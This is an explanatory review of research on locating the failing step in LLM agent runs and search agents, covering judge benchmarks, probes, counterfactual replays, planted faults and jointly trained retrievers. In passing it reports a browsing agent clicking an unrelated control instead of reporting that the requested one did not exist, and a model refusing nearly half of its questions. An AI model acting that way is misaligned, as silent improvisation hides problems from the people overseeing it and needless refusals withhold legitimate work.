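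## Finding the failing step in an agent's run

A search agent's run mixes written reasoning with search queries, retrieved text and sometimes messages between several models, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Suppose an agent handles the Middlemarch question in five steps:

1. It searches for the novel's author and finds George Eliot.
2. It writes that Eliot came from Coventry.
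3. It searches for the river that runs through Coventry.
4. It reads a page about the Sherbourne.
5. It answers "the Sherbourne".

The failing step is the second, because it is the earliest one whose error led to the wrong outcome. To look for such steps, researchers either ask a language model to read the log and identify the step, or change a step, rerun the steps after it and check whether the answer becomes correct.

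### Judges and the Who&When benchmark

Researchers usually test judges on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each label names one agent and one step, called the decisive error, which is the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have made the run succeed. The annotators read the logs separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They didn't rerun the agents to check that the correction would have worked.

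*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as judges on a benchmark with short runs that average nine steps and long, "hand-crafted" runs that average 29.

| Judge | Right step, short runs (%) | Right step, long runs (%) | Right agent, short runs (%) | Right agent, long runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
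| Claude Opus 5 | 50.79 | 35.71 | 66.67 | 82.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.03 | 39.29 | 61.90 | 78.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.38 | 35.71 | 65.08 | 67.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.79 | 25.00 | 61.90 | 57.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.86 | 28.57 | 57.14 | 67.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.94 | 7.14 | 26.98 | 60.71 |

Zheng and colleagues don't state the size of their test set, but their percentages all match whole numbers of runs if it had 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. Opus 5 would then have named the right step in 32 short runs and 10 long ones. With so few runs, its 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 39–63% for the short runs and 21–54% for the long ones. Opus 4.8 named the right step in only one more long run than Opus 5. The gap between the large models and the small open ones is more reliable. On the long runs, the five large models named the right step 25–39% of the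 time and seven small ones 0–11%.

Opus 5 named the right agent more often on the long runs than on the short ones, although long runs should be harder. A judge has only a few agents to choose from, and if one of them causes most of the failures, the judge could score well by always naming that agent. Gemma 3 4B named the right agent in 61% of the long runs but the right step in only 7%.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine runs, the agents had given up on one plan and started another, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the fault. In one of these, the agent in charge told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting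 the problem. In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The difference may be exaggerated, because Ma and colleagues had compared the models' answers with the labels and may have been more willing to doubt labels that differed from those answers. They also found that a judge's accuracy depends on the prompt. Numbering the steps and repeating the annotators' guidance raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24%.

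*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible failing steps, so an evaluation should not treat one step as the only correct answer. It scores ranked lists of steps instead, and reports that models do well at this when researchers sample several answers from them.

### What a probe learns from the labels

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes, classifiers that separate failing steps from the others, on seven small models with up to 7 billion weights. Each probe reads a model's activations at the last token of every step in a log, scores the steps and picks the one with the highest score. On the short runs, the probes picked the right step 37–48% of the time, while the same models answered correctly only 11–24% of the time with the best of three prompts. On the long runs, the probes were right 18–29% of the time and the prompted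 models 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do.

This comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled runs, while the prompted models saw no labels. If annotators tend to choose early steps, or steps by a particular agent, a probe could learn that habit without detecting any error, because activations also reflect a step's position and who wrote it. A classifier that saw only the position and the agent's name would show how much such habits explain, but the study doesn't include one. On the short runs, the probe on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored exactly as well as Claude Sonnet 5 did by reading the logs, which makes it more plausible that the probes learned annotators' habits.

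The probes' scores may also be too high because of how the reported probe was selected. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate probe at two places in every layer and don't say how they chose which one to report. A 28-layer model yields 56 probes, and if they reported the one that scored best on the same 63 runs, its score could be several points above its true accuracy by luck.

They then tried to make the models use the information. They picked out the attention heads that attended most to the failing step in the training runs, took a vote among those heads to select a step in a new run, and pushed the model's output towards that step. On the short runs, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 14.29% with the best prompt to 30.16%. The method needs no label for the new run, but the researchers used labels to choose the heads. A head that always attends to a position where errors are common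 could therefore also have been chosen.

### Logs that include what each agent received

A judge may also fail because the log leaves out information the judge needs. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and messages the agent received. If an agent writes that Eliot came from Coventry, the log may not show whether it guessed or got this from another agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such logs aren't enough to reliably identify the failing step in at least 21% of the benchmark's runs.

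Researchers collected logs of 220 failures from three agent systems, with the inputs included. Their best method, an agent that could search through the log, identified the failing step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in one system, Magentic-One, where the method identified the right step for 8% of the failures that began in the first third of a run and 52% of those that began in the last third. A bad plan may have no visible effect until much later in the run.

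Chen and colleagues also define the failing step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the failing step is the missed check. In a team with a checker, the failing step would be the mistake about Coventry under Who&When's definition, but the checker's approval of it under Chen and colleagues' definition.

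Taken literally, the definition would nearly always select the last step, because an agent that picks its words partly at random could still recover at any earlier step. The annotators therefore had to judge which recoveries were realistic. Before discussion, their chance-corrected agreement on the step was 0.64.

In Magentic-One and the other hand-built system, the failing steps clustered early in the run, so always naming an early step would be a useful baseline for any judge or probe tested on such systems.

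### Replacing one step at a time

A replay tests a suspected step instead of relying on someone's reading of the log. *CausalFlow* does this for each step of a failed run. A language model proposes *K* replacements for step *s_i*, and the system works out what would happen in the rest of the run after each one. The step counts as responsible if any replacement leads to success:

$$\text{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \mathbb{1}\,[\text{the run succeeds with replacement } k \text{ of } s_i]$$

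CRS stands for causal responsibility score, which is always 0 or 1. The main experiments use three replacements per step, and some follow-up tests use five.

Counting a single success makes the score vulnerable to luck. If a replacement has a 10% chance of rescuing a run by luck, at least one of three replacements will do so 27% of the time, and at least one of five 41% of the time. In a ten-step run with three tries per step, there is a 96% chance that at least one step will be blamed by luck alone. A 10% rate is realistic for search agents, since Jiao and colleagues rescued 7–17% of failed searches just by restarting them.

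*CausalFlow* seems to identify many steps as responsible for a failure. In a follow-up test on 100 failed runs of school maths problems, at least two of five replacements succeeded for 615 of the 825 steps. That is about six responsible steps per run, although the paper reports only one or two for most repaired runs.

Another figure suggests that some of these verdicts don't repeat. By the paper's formulas, a step is blamed only if it has a successful replacement, yet the paper reports that only 68–84% of blamed steps have one, depending on the benchmark. If these figures come from testing the replacements a second time, up to 32% of the verdicts did not repeat.

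On three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted or judged the outcome of the changed run, and the system didn't rerun the later steps. People reviewed a sample of the rescues on the two browsing benchmarks and agreed with 45 of the 51 they could assess.

### Replacements that contain the answer

Suppose we replace the agent's second step with "Eliot came from Nuneaton, where the river is the Anker." The run now succeeds, but writing the answer into almost any other step could have the same effect. The success shows only that the agent would use the answer if it had it.

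*CausalFlow* runs this risk because its prompt gives the right answer to the model that writes the replacements, with an instruction not to use it directly. A follow-up test removed the answer from the prompt:

| Benchmark | Successful replacements, answer in prompt (%) | Successful replacements, no answer in prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SealQA Hard (difficult web searches) | 62.6 | 41.4 |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web searches) | 64.7 | 58.7 |
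| MBPP (programming) | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.9 | 61.4 |

On SealQA Hard, about a third of the successes disappeared, which suggests the instruction didn't stop the answer from influencing the replacements. The comparison covers only 21 runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Withholding the answer doesn't fully remove the problem, because the model that writes the replacement may draw on facts that the agent lacked.

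### Second chances for later steps

Rerunning everything after a changed step can also lead an experimenter to blame the wrong step. Suppose the experimenter rewords the agent's first search, which was fine. The agent then writes its second step again and this time happens to recall Nuneaton. The run succeeds, so the experimenter blames the first search. The same thing can happen with any step before the real mistake.

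A fairer test also reruns the agent from the same point with the step unchanged, then compares the two success rates. If the agent succeeds in 10% of the unchanged reruns and 60% of the changed ones, the change raised the success rate by 50 percentage points. The comparison takes many more than five tries. By a standard calculation, reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 10% one requires about 60 reruns of each kind for every step tested.

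Letting a judge choose which steps to test can save effort. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, splits a run wherever the agents made a new plan and has a judge name a suspected step in each part. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that step and lets the agents continue. These edits rescued 18% of the failed runs on one set of tasks, 28% on another and 49% on a set of maths problems. Different edits could each rescue the same run, which supports the argument against single labels.

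If the agents carry out the edit and still fail, Ma and colleagues count the judge's hypothesis as refuted. But a second mistake later in the run would give the same result, even if the judge was right about the first. The replays confirmed or refuted only 30–60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided.

Chen and colleagues also used replays to check the steps a judge had flagged, but the benefit was smaller. The replays increased the number of correctly named steps from 67 to 73 out of 220, according to a calculation from the paper's results for each system.

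### Restoring the original situation

A replay is informative only if it starts from the same situation the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how well this works in a simulated environment by saving its state at 24 points, restoring each one and comparing what happened next with the original run. A fixed program made all the decisions, so no language model could add randomness.

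When the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and 20 of them diverged when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states were identical to the originals but left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Saving that position as well removed every divergence. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. None of the divergences changed the final result, but the fixed program retried failed tools, and a language model might have reacted differently.

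Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should edit that part of the history, run the agent again, and report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. Several existing methods run such tests, but none that they examined reports how close that match is.

Even a perfect replay may not show which step caused the failure if the mistake changed something outside the agent's history. For example, if an agent overwrites a file by mistake, correcting its record of what it did leaves the damaged file in place. The experimenter also has to repair the file, or else restart from before the mistake.

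### Planting a fault at a known step

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failure themselves. *When Failures Propagate* does this with search agents, treating each search and its results as one hop:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers MuSiQue questions that need three hops. The researchers keep only the runs with right answers.
2. At a chosen hop, software removes the evidence, replaces it with irrelevant documents, or adds a false or outdated claim.
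3. The agent continues from there and can search again.
4. If the final answer is wrong, each diagnostic method tries to name the hop with the fault.

The agent recovered from 82–84% of the faults, and the rate hardly differed between hops. That left 100 failures to diagnose. The table shows how often each method identified the right hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (36 failures) | Fault at hop 3 (21 failures) |
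|---|---|---|---|
| Log rule | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge reading the log | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repairing one hop and keeping the later evidence | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Always naming hop 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The log rule measures how much of the right answer's wording appears in the evidence at each hop and marks the earliest hop with too little of it as the failing step. In the Middlemarch run, the page naming the author wouldn't mention the Anker, so the rule would mark the first search as the failure even though that search was fine. The rule picked hop 1 in 96% of the failures and did worse overall than always picking hop 1.

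*When Failures Propagate* calls this rule "Doctor-RAG", after Jiao and colleagues' method, but the rule is a simplified stand-in. The real Doctor-RAG uses a trained model that reads the whole run, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of how well it works.

Nobody has tested the trained model on these planted faults. Jiao and colleagues report that it assigned the same error type as Qwen3.5-Plus in 81.3% of cases, but Qwen3.5-Plus had supplied its training labels, so this figure mainly measures imitation. Agreement was 89% for retrieval errors but only 62% for searches the agent had misdirected. In the Coventry run, Doctor-RAG's rules would place the failure at step 3, the first misdirected search, although the false belief appeared in step 2.

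Locating the failing step seems to help with repairs. Doctor-RAG's gain of 11.4 points on MuSiQue fell to 8.6 when its repairs restarted from the beginning of the run instead of from the step it had identified.

### A test of the second-chance problem

*When Failures Propagate* includes another experiment in which the software changed a single fact in otherwise relevant evidence. The researchers compared two kinds of replay, both of which repaired one hop by searching again. One kept the evidence from the later hops, and the other let the agent redo those hops.

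| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (51 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the log | 43% | 49% |
| Repairing one hop and keeping the later evidence | 88% | 59% |
| Repairing one hop and redoing the later ones | 92% | 14% |

Redoing the later hops worked very well for faults at hop 1 and badly for faults at hop 2. Both replays tested hop 1 first and stopped as soon as a repair produced the right answer. When the fault was at hop 2, restarting from hop 1 made the agent search again at hop 2, and the new search returned clean documents. The run then succeeded, which is probably why this replay wrongly identified hop 1 as the failing step.

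Keeping the later evidence can also mislead. If a fault at hop 2 misdirected the agent's third search, repairing only hop 2 leaves that search's results in place, and the answer may stay wrong. This method's ten-point lead over the judge at hop 2 could easily be chance, and the method used about 45% more tokens per correct diagnosis. For faults at hop 3, the judge was right 57% of the time, while the replays, limited to two attempts, never tested that hop.

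In one run, the methods placed the error at three different hops. The agent had to identify a country, East Timor, and then name its president. At hop 2, the software replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison", and the agent eventually answered that the president's name wasn't provided. The log rule and the replay that redid the later hops placed the error at hop 1, and the judge placed it at hop 3. Only the replay that kept the later evidence correctly placed it at hop 2.

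### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault gives a more accurate label than an annotator can, because the experimenter knows that the original run succeeded and knows exactly what changed. But some runs might have failed after the restart even without the fault. *When Failures Propagate* doesn't yet include a control in which the agent restarts with nothing changed. If 5% of the runs would have failed anyway, those runs would account for nearly a third of the failures in the paper's first experiment.

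*Who&When Pro* (2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. Its software replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, the dataset includes only errors that turn success into failure. Inserted errors can leave clues that no natural failure would have. *BLADE* (2026), which also tests its method on this dataset, had to strip the files of information that revealed where the errors were.

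Natural faults may also be harder to diagnose. Every planted fault begins with a question that the agent had answered correctly, whereas natural failures include many questions that it can't answer. A run that fails naturally can also contain several mistakes.

The cause of a natural fault is also more likely to persist. An agent that believes Eliot came from Coventry will probably make the same mistake when it tries again. A planted passage disappears with the next search because it was never added to the document collection. Agents may therefore recover less often from their own false beliefs, or from false documents in the collection, than the 82–84% recovery rate suggests.

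*AgenTracer* offers some evidence that what a model learns from artificial labels carries over to natural failures. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on failures labelled by replaying runs and planting faults. On Who&When, whose failures are natural, the model outperformed much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. Because the training data combined labels from both methods, the result doesn't show how much the planted faults contributed.

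## Systems whose parts are trained together

A repair test replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. The result is easiest to interpret if the other parts don't depend on the specific one it removes. End-to-end training makes that less likely because it adjusts several parts at once, based on whether the final answer is correct.

| Arrangement | What the final answer trains | What an engineer can still swap |
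|---|---|---|
| Frozen parts joined by code | Nothing | The retriever, the reranker, the generator and the collection |
| Retriever and generator trained together | Both models | Either model, though its partner has adapted to it, and the collection |
| One model trained to use a search tool | The model that writes queries, reads and answers | The retriever and the collection, but not the query writer alone |
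| An agent that searches files with terminal commands | Depends on the model's developer | The model, the commands and the collection; there is no retriever |

### A retriever that learns from its generator

In 2020, Google's REALM and the Facebook system that gave RAG its name trained retrievers and generators together, and Meta's Atlas followed in 2022. In the simplest version, the system averages over the passages it might use:

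$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the right answer and *z* a passage. The retriever supplies the first probability in the sum and the generator the second. Training raises *P(y | x)*, which changes the retriever's score for each passage in proportion to

$$P(z \mid x)\left[\frac{P(y \mid x, z)}{P(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

A passage's score rises if the generator does better with it than on average, so nobody has to label which passages are relevant. But the retriever learns what helps this particular generator. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for a page on Nuneaton and a page on Coventry:

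| Generator | Chance of "the Anker" with the Nuneaton page | With the Coventry page | Change to the Nuneaton page's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads its passages well | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.25 |
| Knows the answer by heart | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Misreads the Nuneaton page | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.25 |

The third generator misreads the right page, and training with it therefore trains the retriever to avoid that page. An engineer who later saw in a log that the page was not retrieved would attribute the error to the retriever, although it began with the generator's misreading.

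Newer systems may train the retriever and the search agent in turns. In *Agentic-R* (2026), the retriever stays fixed while the agent trains, and the agent's runs then provide training data for the retriever.

### One reward for the whole run

Search-R1, a 2025 system, leaves the retriever alone and trains a language model to use it. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, give the objective:

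$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(y \mid x; R)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x; R)\bigr]$$

The model *π* uses a search engine *R* to produce a run *y*, which contains the model's reasoning, its queries and the search results. The reward *r* is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting version.

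In one common training method, the model attempts each question several times, and the software compares each reward with the group's average. If one of four attempts is right, everything the model wrote in that attempt gets a score of +1.73, and everything in the other three gets −0.58. A useful query and a lucky guess in the same attempt therefore get the same score. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

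Stored knowledge can affect how a model learns to search. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that a widely used copy of Wikipedia lacked evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. A model trained with the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It answered 831 of them correctly on every attempt, and those did not influence training. The other 866, about a tenth of the training set, did, and training on them probably rewarded many searches that had contributed nothing.

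Adding the missing documents to the training data raised scores by two to six points. Zhao and colleagues call this a larger effect than the choice of training method, although their four methods differ by almost five points on average. When they instead removed the questions that lacked evidence, the version of Wikipedia used for training hardly mattered.

Training on the final answer doesn't necessarily improve retrieval either. On 2,000 other questions with labelled evidence, three of the four methods had lower recall than their untrained counterparts. Search-R1's recall was 37.2%, compared with 41.7% without training. One of the other drops was only half a percentage point, which probably means little.

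Rewarding retrieval separately isn't an easy solution. Jin and colleagues gave the model a small extra reward when it retrieved a passage containing the answer but answered wrongly. Average scores fell in three of four comparisons and rose slightly in the fourth.

Training can also change how well a model uses what it finds. *QAgent* (2025) reports on a search agent trained in two rounds and tested with the same document each time. The agent used the document best after the first round, which was end-to-end, and did worse after the second, which was meant to help it generalise. *QAgent* attributes the decline to the second round's emphasis on finding information over using it. *s3* (2025) separates the two functions by training only the model that searches and leaving the generator unchanged.

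### More reasoning finds more evidence

Changing one function can alter another's score even without further training. Chen and colleagues varied the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B in BrowseComp-Plus, their test of search agents on a closed collection of documents.

| Retriever | Reasoning effort | Evidence recall (%) | Right answers (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
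| BM25 | Low | 5.36 | 4.11 | 1.9 |
| BM25 | High | 31.98 | 21.08 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | Low | 17.37 | 13.37 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | High | 49.29 | 34.58 | 23.9 |

When the model reasoned more, the weaker retriever returned almost twice as much evidence as the stronger one did when the model reasoned little. This is another sign that evidence recall depends on the model as well as the retriever.

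With the better retriever, raising the effort increased accuracy by 21 points. The errors this fixed are hard to classify as failures of either retrieval or reasoning. In many of the low-effort runs, the model never received the evidence, so someone checking the logs would attribute the errors to retrieval. But the retriever was the same at both effort levels. The problem is better described as a failure of the reasoning that controls retrieval, because the model stopped searching too soon.

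Better queries may have contributed too. Evidence recall per search fell from about 9 percentage points to 2, which is consistent with the model mostly searching more, although later searches would find less new evidence in any case. An experimenter could separate the effect of better queries from that of more searches by limiting the model to two searches at both effort levels. If evidence recall still rose with effort, the queries had improved. High effort may also have helped the model reason from the documents it found.

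The interaction between effort and retriever also differs between the models. For gpt-oss-20B it is 34.58 − 21.08 − 13.37 + 4.11 = +4.24 points, so making both improvements gains more than the sum of their separate gains. For the larger gpt-oss-120B, the same calculation gives −1.20 points.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from August 2026 reached opposite conclusions about what limits search agents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, found that missing evidence accounted for most errors in five of six agents. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, attributed only 22.8% of failures to evidence the agent never found, and concluded that most failures are not retrieval failures.

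| | Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Six open models | Eight open models, three of them also in the other study |
| Questions | 830 from BrowseComp-Plus | Five sets, searched on the live web |
| Failures counted | Wrong and unanswered questions | 1,243 wrong answers with one identifiable critical mistake |
| Meaning of missing evidence | The agent retrieved no document sufficient for the answer | The first decisive mistake was failing to look for key evidence |
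| Labelling | A fixed rule applied to human relevance labels | One annotator per run, starting from a language model's suggestions |
| Share of failures | 48.0–64.1% | 22.8% |

The choice of agents explains little of the difference. In the second study, agents that searched less had more failures from missing evidence, but these made up at most 33% of their failures.

The live web doesn't explain it either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated their study on the live web with 200 questions from BrowseComp, one of the five sets in the other study. A language model judged whether each of four agents had gathered enough facts, and missing evidence accounted for 68–88% of the errors.

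Excluding unanswered questions changes the results a lot for some agents. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer to 38% of the questions, usually because it had filled its context window. By then it had often found a sufficient document. Counting only answered questions lowers the share of its errors that involve missing evidence from 56.9% to 39.0%. For Kimi K2.6, the share falls from 48.0% to 24.4%, close to the other study's overall figure. But DeepSeek V4 Pro answered nearly every question, so unanswered ones make up at most about 2% of its errors. More than half of its errors still involve missing evidence.

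Liang and colleagues also discarded 431 of 1,674 wrong answers, for example because a search tool had returned nothing or because several mistakes seemed equally important. Even if all 431 had lacked evidence, the share of wrong answers that lacked evidence would rise only to 43%.

The definitions probably explain most of the remaining difference. Suppose an agent finds a page on Eliot's schooldays in Coventry, takes Coventry for her birthplace and never searches for Nuneaton. Under Liu, Zhu and colleagues' rule, this would count as missing evidence, because the agent never retrieved the right page. Liang and colleagues label the earliest decisive mistake, which led to the missing page, so they would probably call this "Entity-Relation Misbinding", their category for a relevant fact attached to the wrong person or relation. If an agent settles on a wrong candidate too early and stops looking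 for others, they call the error "Candidate Mismanagement", their largest category.

Liang and colleagues' own data suggest that many such runs lacked evidence. The right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of all failures, and in only about 29% after excluding failures already attributed to missing evidence. They cite the 25.0% as support for their view that using evidence is the main problem, but the exact answer was absent from the other three quarters of failed runs. In some of those, the retrieved text may have contained the answer in another form, such as a list of publications that the agent had to count.

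Liu, Zhu and colleagues' rule counts an error as a failure to use evidence if the agent retrieved even one sufficient document. But the search tool returned only a short extract, so the agent may never have received the part with the answer.

The two groups agree more about which component to repair. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the missing evidence to the agents' queries, because agents using the same retriever found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the sufficient documents. This shows that agents differ in how they write queries, but the retriever may still cause errors that all of them make. In BrowseComp-Plus, replacing BM25 with the better retriever raised GPT-5's evidence recall from 61.7% to 79.0%, so changing the retriever can also recover missing evidence.

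### Different models, different leading failures

A single ranking of causes may not hold across models anyway. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), published in March, tested agents on questions about 800 PDF documents and sorted 3,273 errors:

| Failure | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong document | 35.7 |
| Right page, wrong answer | 28.8 |
| Right document, wrong page | 23.0 |
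| Refusal to answer | 12.6 |

Individual models differed considerably from this average. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to find the right document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find it on only 4.0% of questions and misread the right page on 8.6%. GPT-4.1 Nano refused to answer 48.2% of the time.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what limits the best systems. It concludes from the errors that retrieval is largely solved for them and that extracting the answer is the bottleneck. But it also reports that people given the right pages answered 99.4% of the questions, while people who had to search answered 82.2%, and it takes this gap as evidence that retrieval is the bottleneck.

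Giving people the right pages almost eliminated their misreadings, presumably because they could focus on the relevant text, so the second argument is wrong to assume that supplying the pages fixes only retrieval. On questions that people got wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got right, 64% of the human errors were failures of comprehension. The gap between the two human scores therefore includes reading errors, and it doesn't measure how much a perfect retriever would help an AI agent.

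### Searching without a retriever

Some agents now search a collection directly with terminal commands such as grep, which lists every line that contains a given piece of text. An agent could search for lines with "Nuneaton", keep only those with "river", and then read the surrounding paragraph.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, compared this approach with an ordinary retriever on BrowseComp-Plus. With terminal commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the whole test cost about 30% less. The agent with commands got 176 questions right that the agent with the retriever got wrong, and the reverse happened for 76. For those 176 questions, the retriever had returned:

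| Sufficient documents returned | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Some | 83 |
| All | 59 |

Under Liu, Zhu and colleagues' rule, only the 34 questions in the first row would count as retrieval failures. Yet all 176 answers became correct after the retriever was replaced, including 59 for which the old retriever had already returned every sufficient document. The software running the agent also changed, and some of the 176 corrections may be due to chance, since 76 other answers went from correct to wrong. Still, replacing the retriever apparently fixed errors that someone checking the logs would attribute to reasoning.

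A smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave a more surprising result on 100 questions. With the retriever, it found 56.7% of the sufficient documents and answered 45% of the questions correctly. With terminal commands, it found only 28.0% of the documents but answered 73% of the questions correctly. It found at least one sufficient document about equally often in both conditions, but the commands let it select much smaller pieces of text.

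Liu, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between evidence recall and accuracy across six agents that shared a retriever. The correlation evidently doesn't hold when the search method changes.

Without a retriever, no component can rank the right page too low. If the agent misses the page, either its command didn't match the text or the software shortened the output before the model read it. An agent that searches for "Nuneaton" and "river" on the same line would miss a line that refers to Nuneaton only as "the town". The failed search is visible in the log, but the error could be a bad query, a wrong guess about how the author phrased the fact, or both.

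When a system has no retriever, another part has to do the retriever's work. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, Claude's average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was only 37.5%.

### What happens after a swap

Keeping stages is useful in practice because engineers can record the text that passes between two parts and replace either part. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers changed the tools of a trained search agent without retraining it. One change let the agent filter pages by exact conditions, such as a word in the title, before a ranker ordered them. The filter helped with all three rankers on all three sets of questions.

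Repairs based on a diagnosis can also work when one model does all the reasoning. Liang and colleagues resumed Kimi K2.6's failed runs from the step their tool had identified and added the tool's suggested correction. This fixed 17.4% of the runs, while starting again without help fixed 9.4% and a general hint to reconsider, placed at the same step, fixed 5.6%. The content of the diagnosis seems to matter, whether or not it names the right category of error.

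The but-for test can mislead when parts are trained together, because they adapt to each other. Jin and colleagues found that an agent trained with a search engine that returned random text learned to stop searching. If an engineer then supplied a perfect retriever, the agent might never use it, and its answers would stay wrong. The test would then indicate that retrieval was not the cause, although bad retrieval during training had taught the agent not to search.

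Direct tests of less extreme swaps mostly show little sign that agents depend on the particular search engine they were trained with. Jin and colleagues report that trained agents are generally robust to a change of search engine, and that stronger engines give better results. *SAGE* (2026) reports that agents trained to search Wikipedia transferred well to Google Search. In BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model with five retrievers. Its accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 10.4% and rose with the quality of the retriever. However, the model searched fewer than two times per question, so the test had little chance of revealing any dependence on a particular retriever.

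A swap can look successful and still hide adaptation. These are invented scores for two agents, each trained with one retriever and tested with both:

| Right answers (%) | Tested with BM25 | Tested with a better retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with BM25 | 30 | 40 |
| Agent trained with the better retriever | 26 | 44 |

Each retriever works best with the agent that trained with it, even though both agents improve with the better retriever and so seem robust. The interaction is 30 + 44 − 40 − 26 = 8 points. A repair test on the first agent would show a 10-point gain from the better retriever, but training the agent with that retriever from the start would gain 14 points.

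*CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind, with a critic instead of a retriever. A single model alternated between searching, as the agent, and giving feedback on its own search, as the critic. Training improved the two roles in turn over five rounds, and the test then paired agents with critics from different rounds. Replacing the original critic with the final one raised the final agent's score from 80.6% to 84.0%, but from the third round on, each agent did best with the critic from its own round.

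A critic may be more closely tied to its agent than a retriever is, because it responds to that agent's particular mistakes. Here the critic and agent also shared all their weights. If agents adapt to their retrievers in the same way, an engineer would have to retrain the agent with a new retriever to find out how much the retriever could help. The gain would then come from the pair, so crediting the retriever alone would be misleading.
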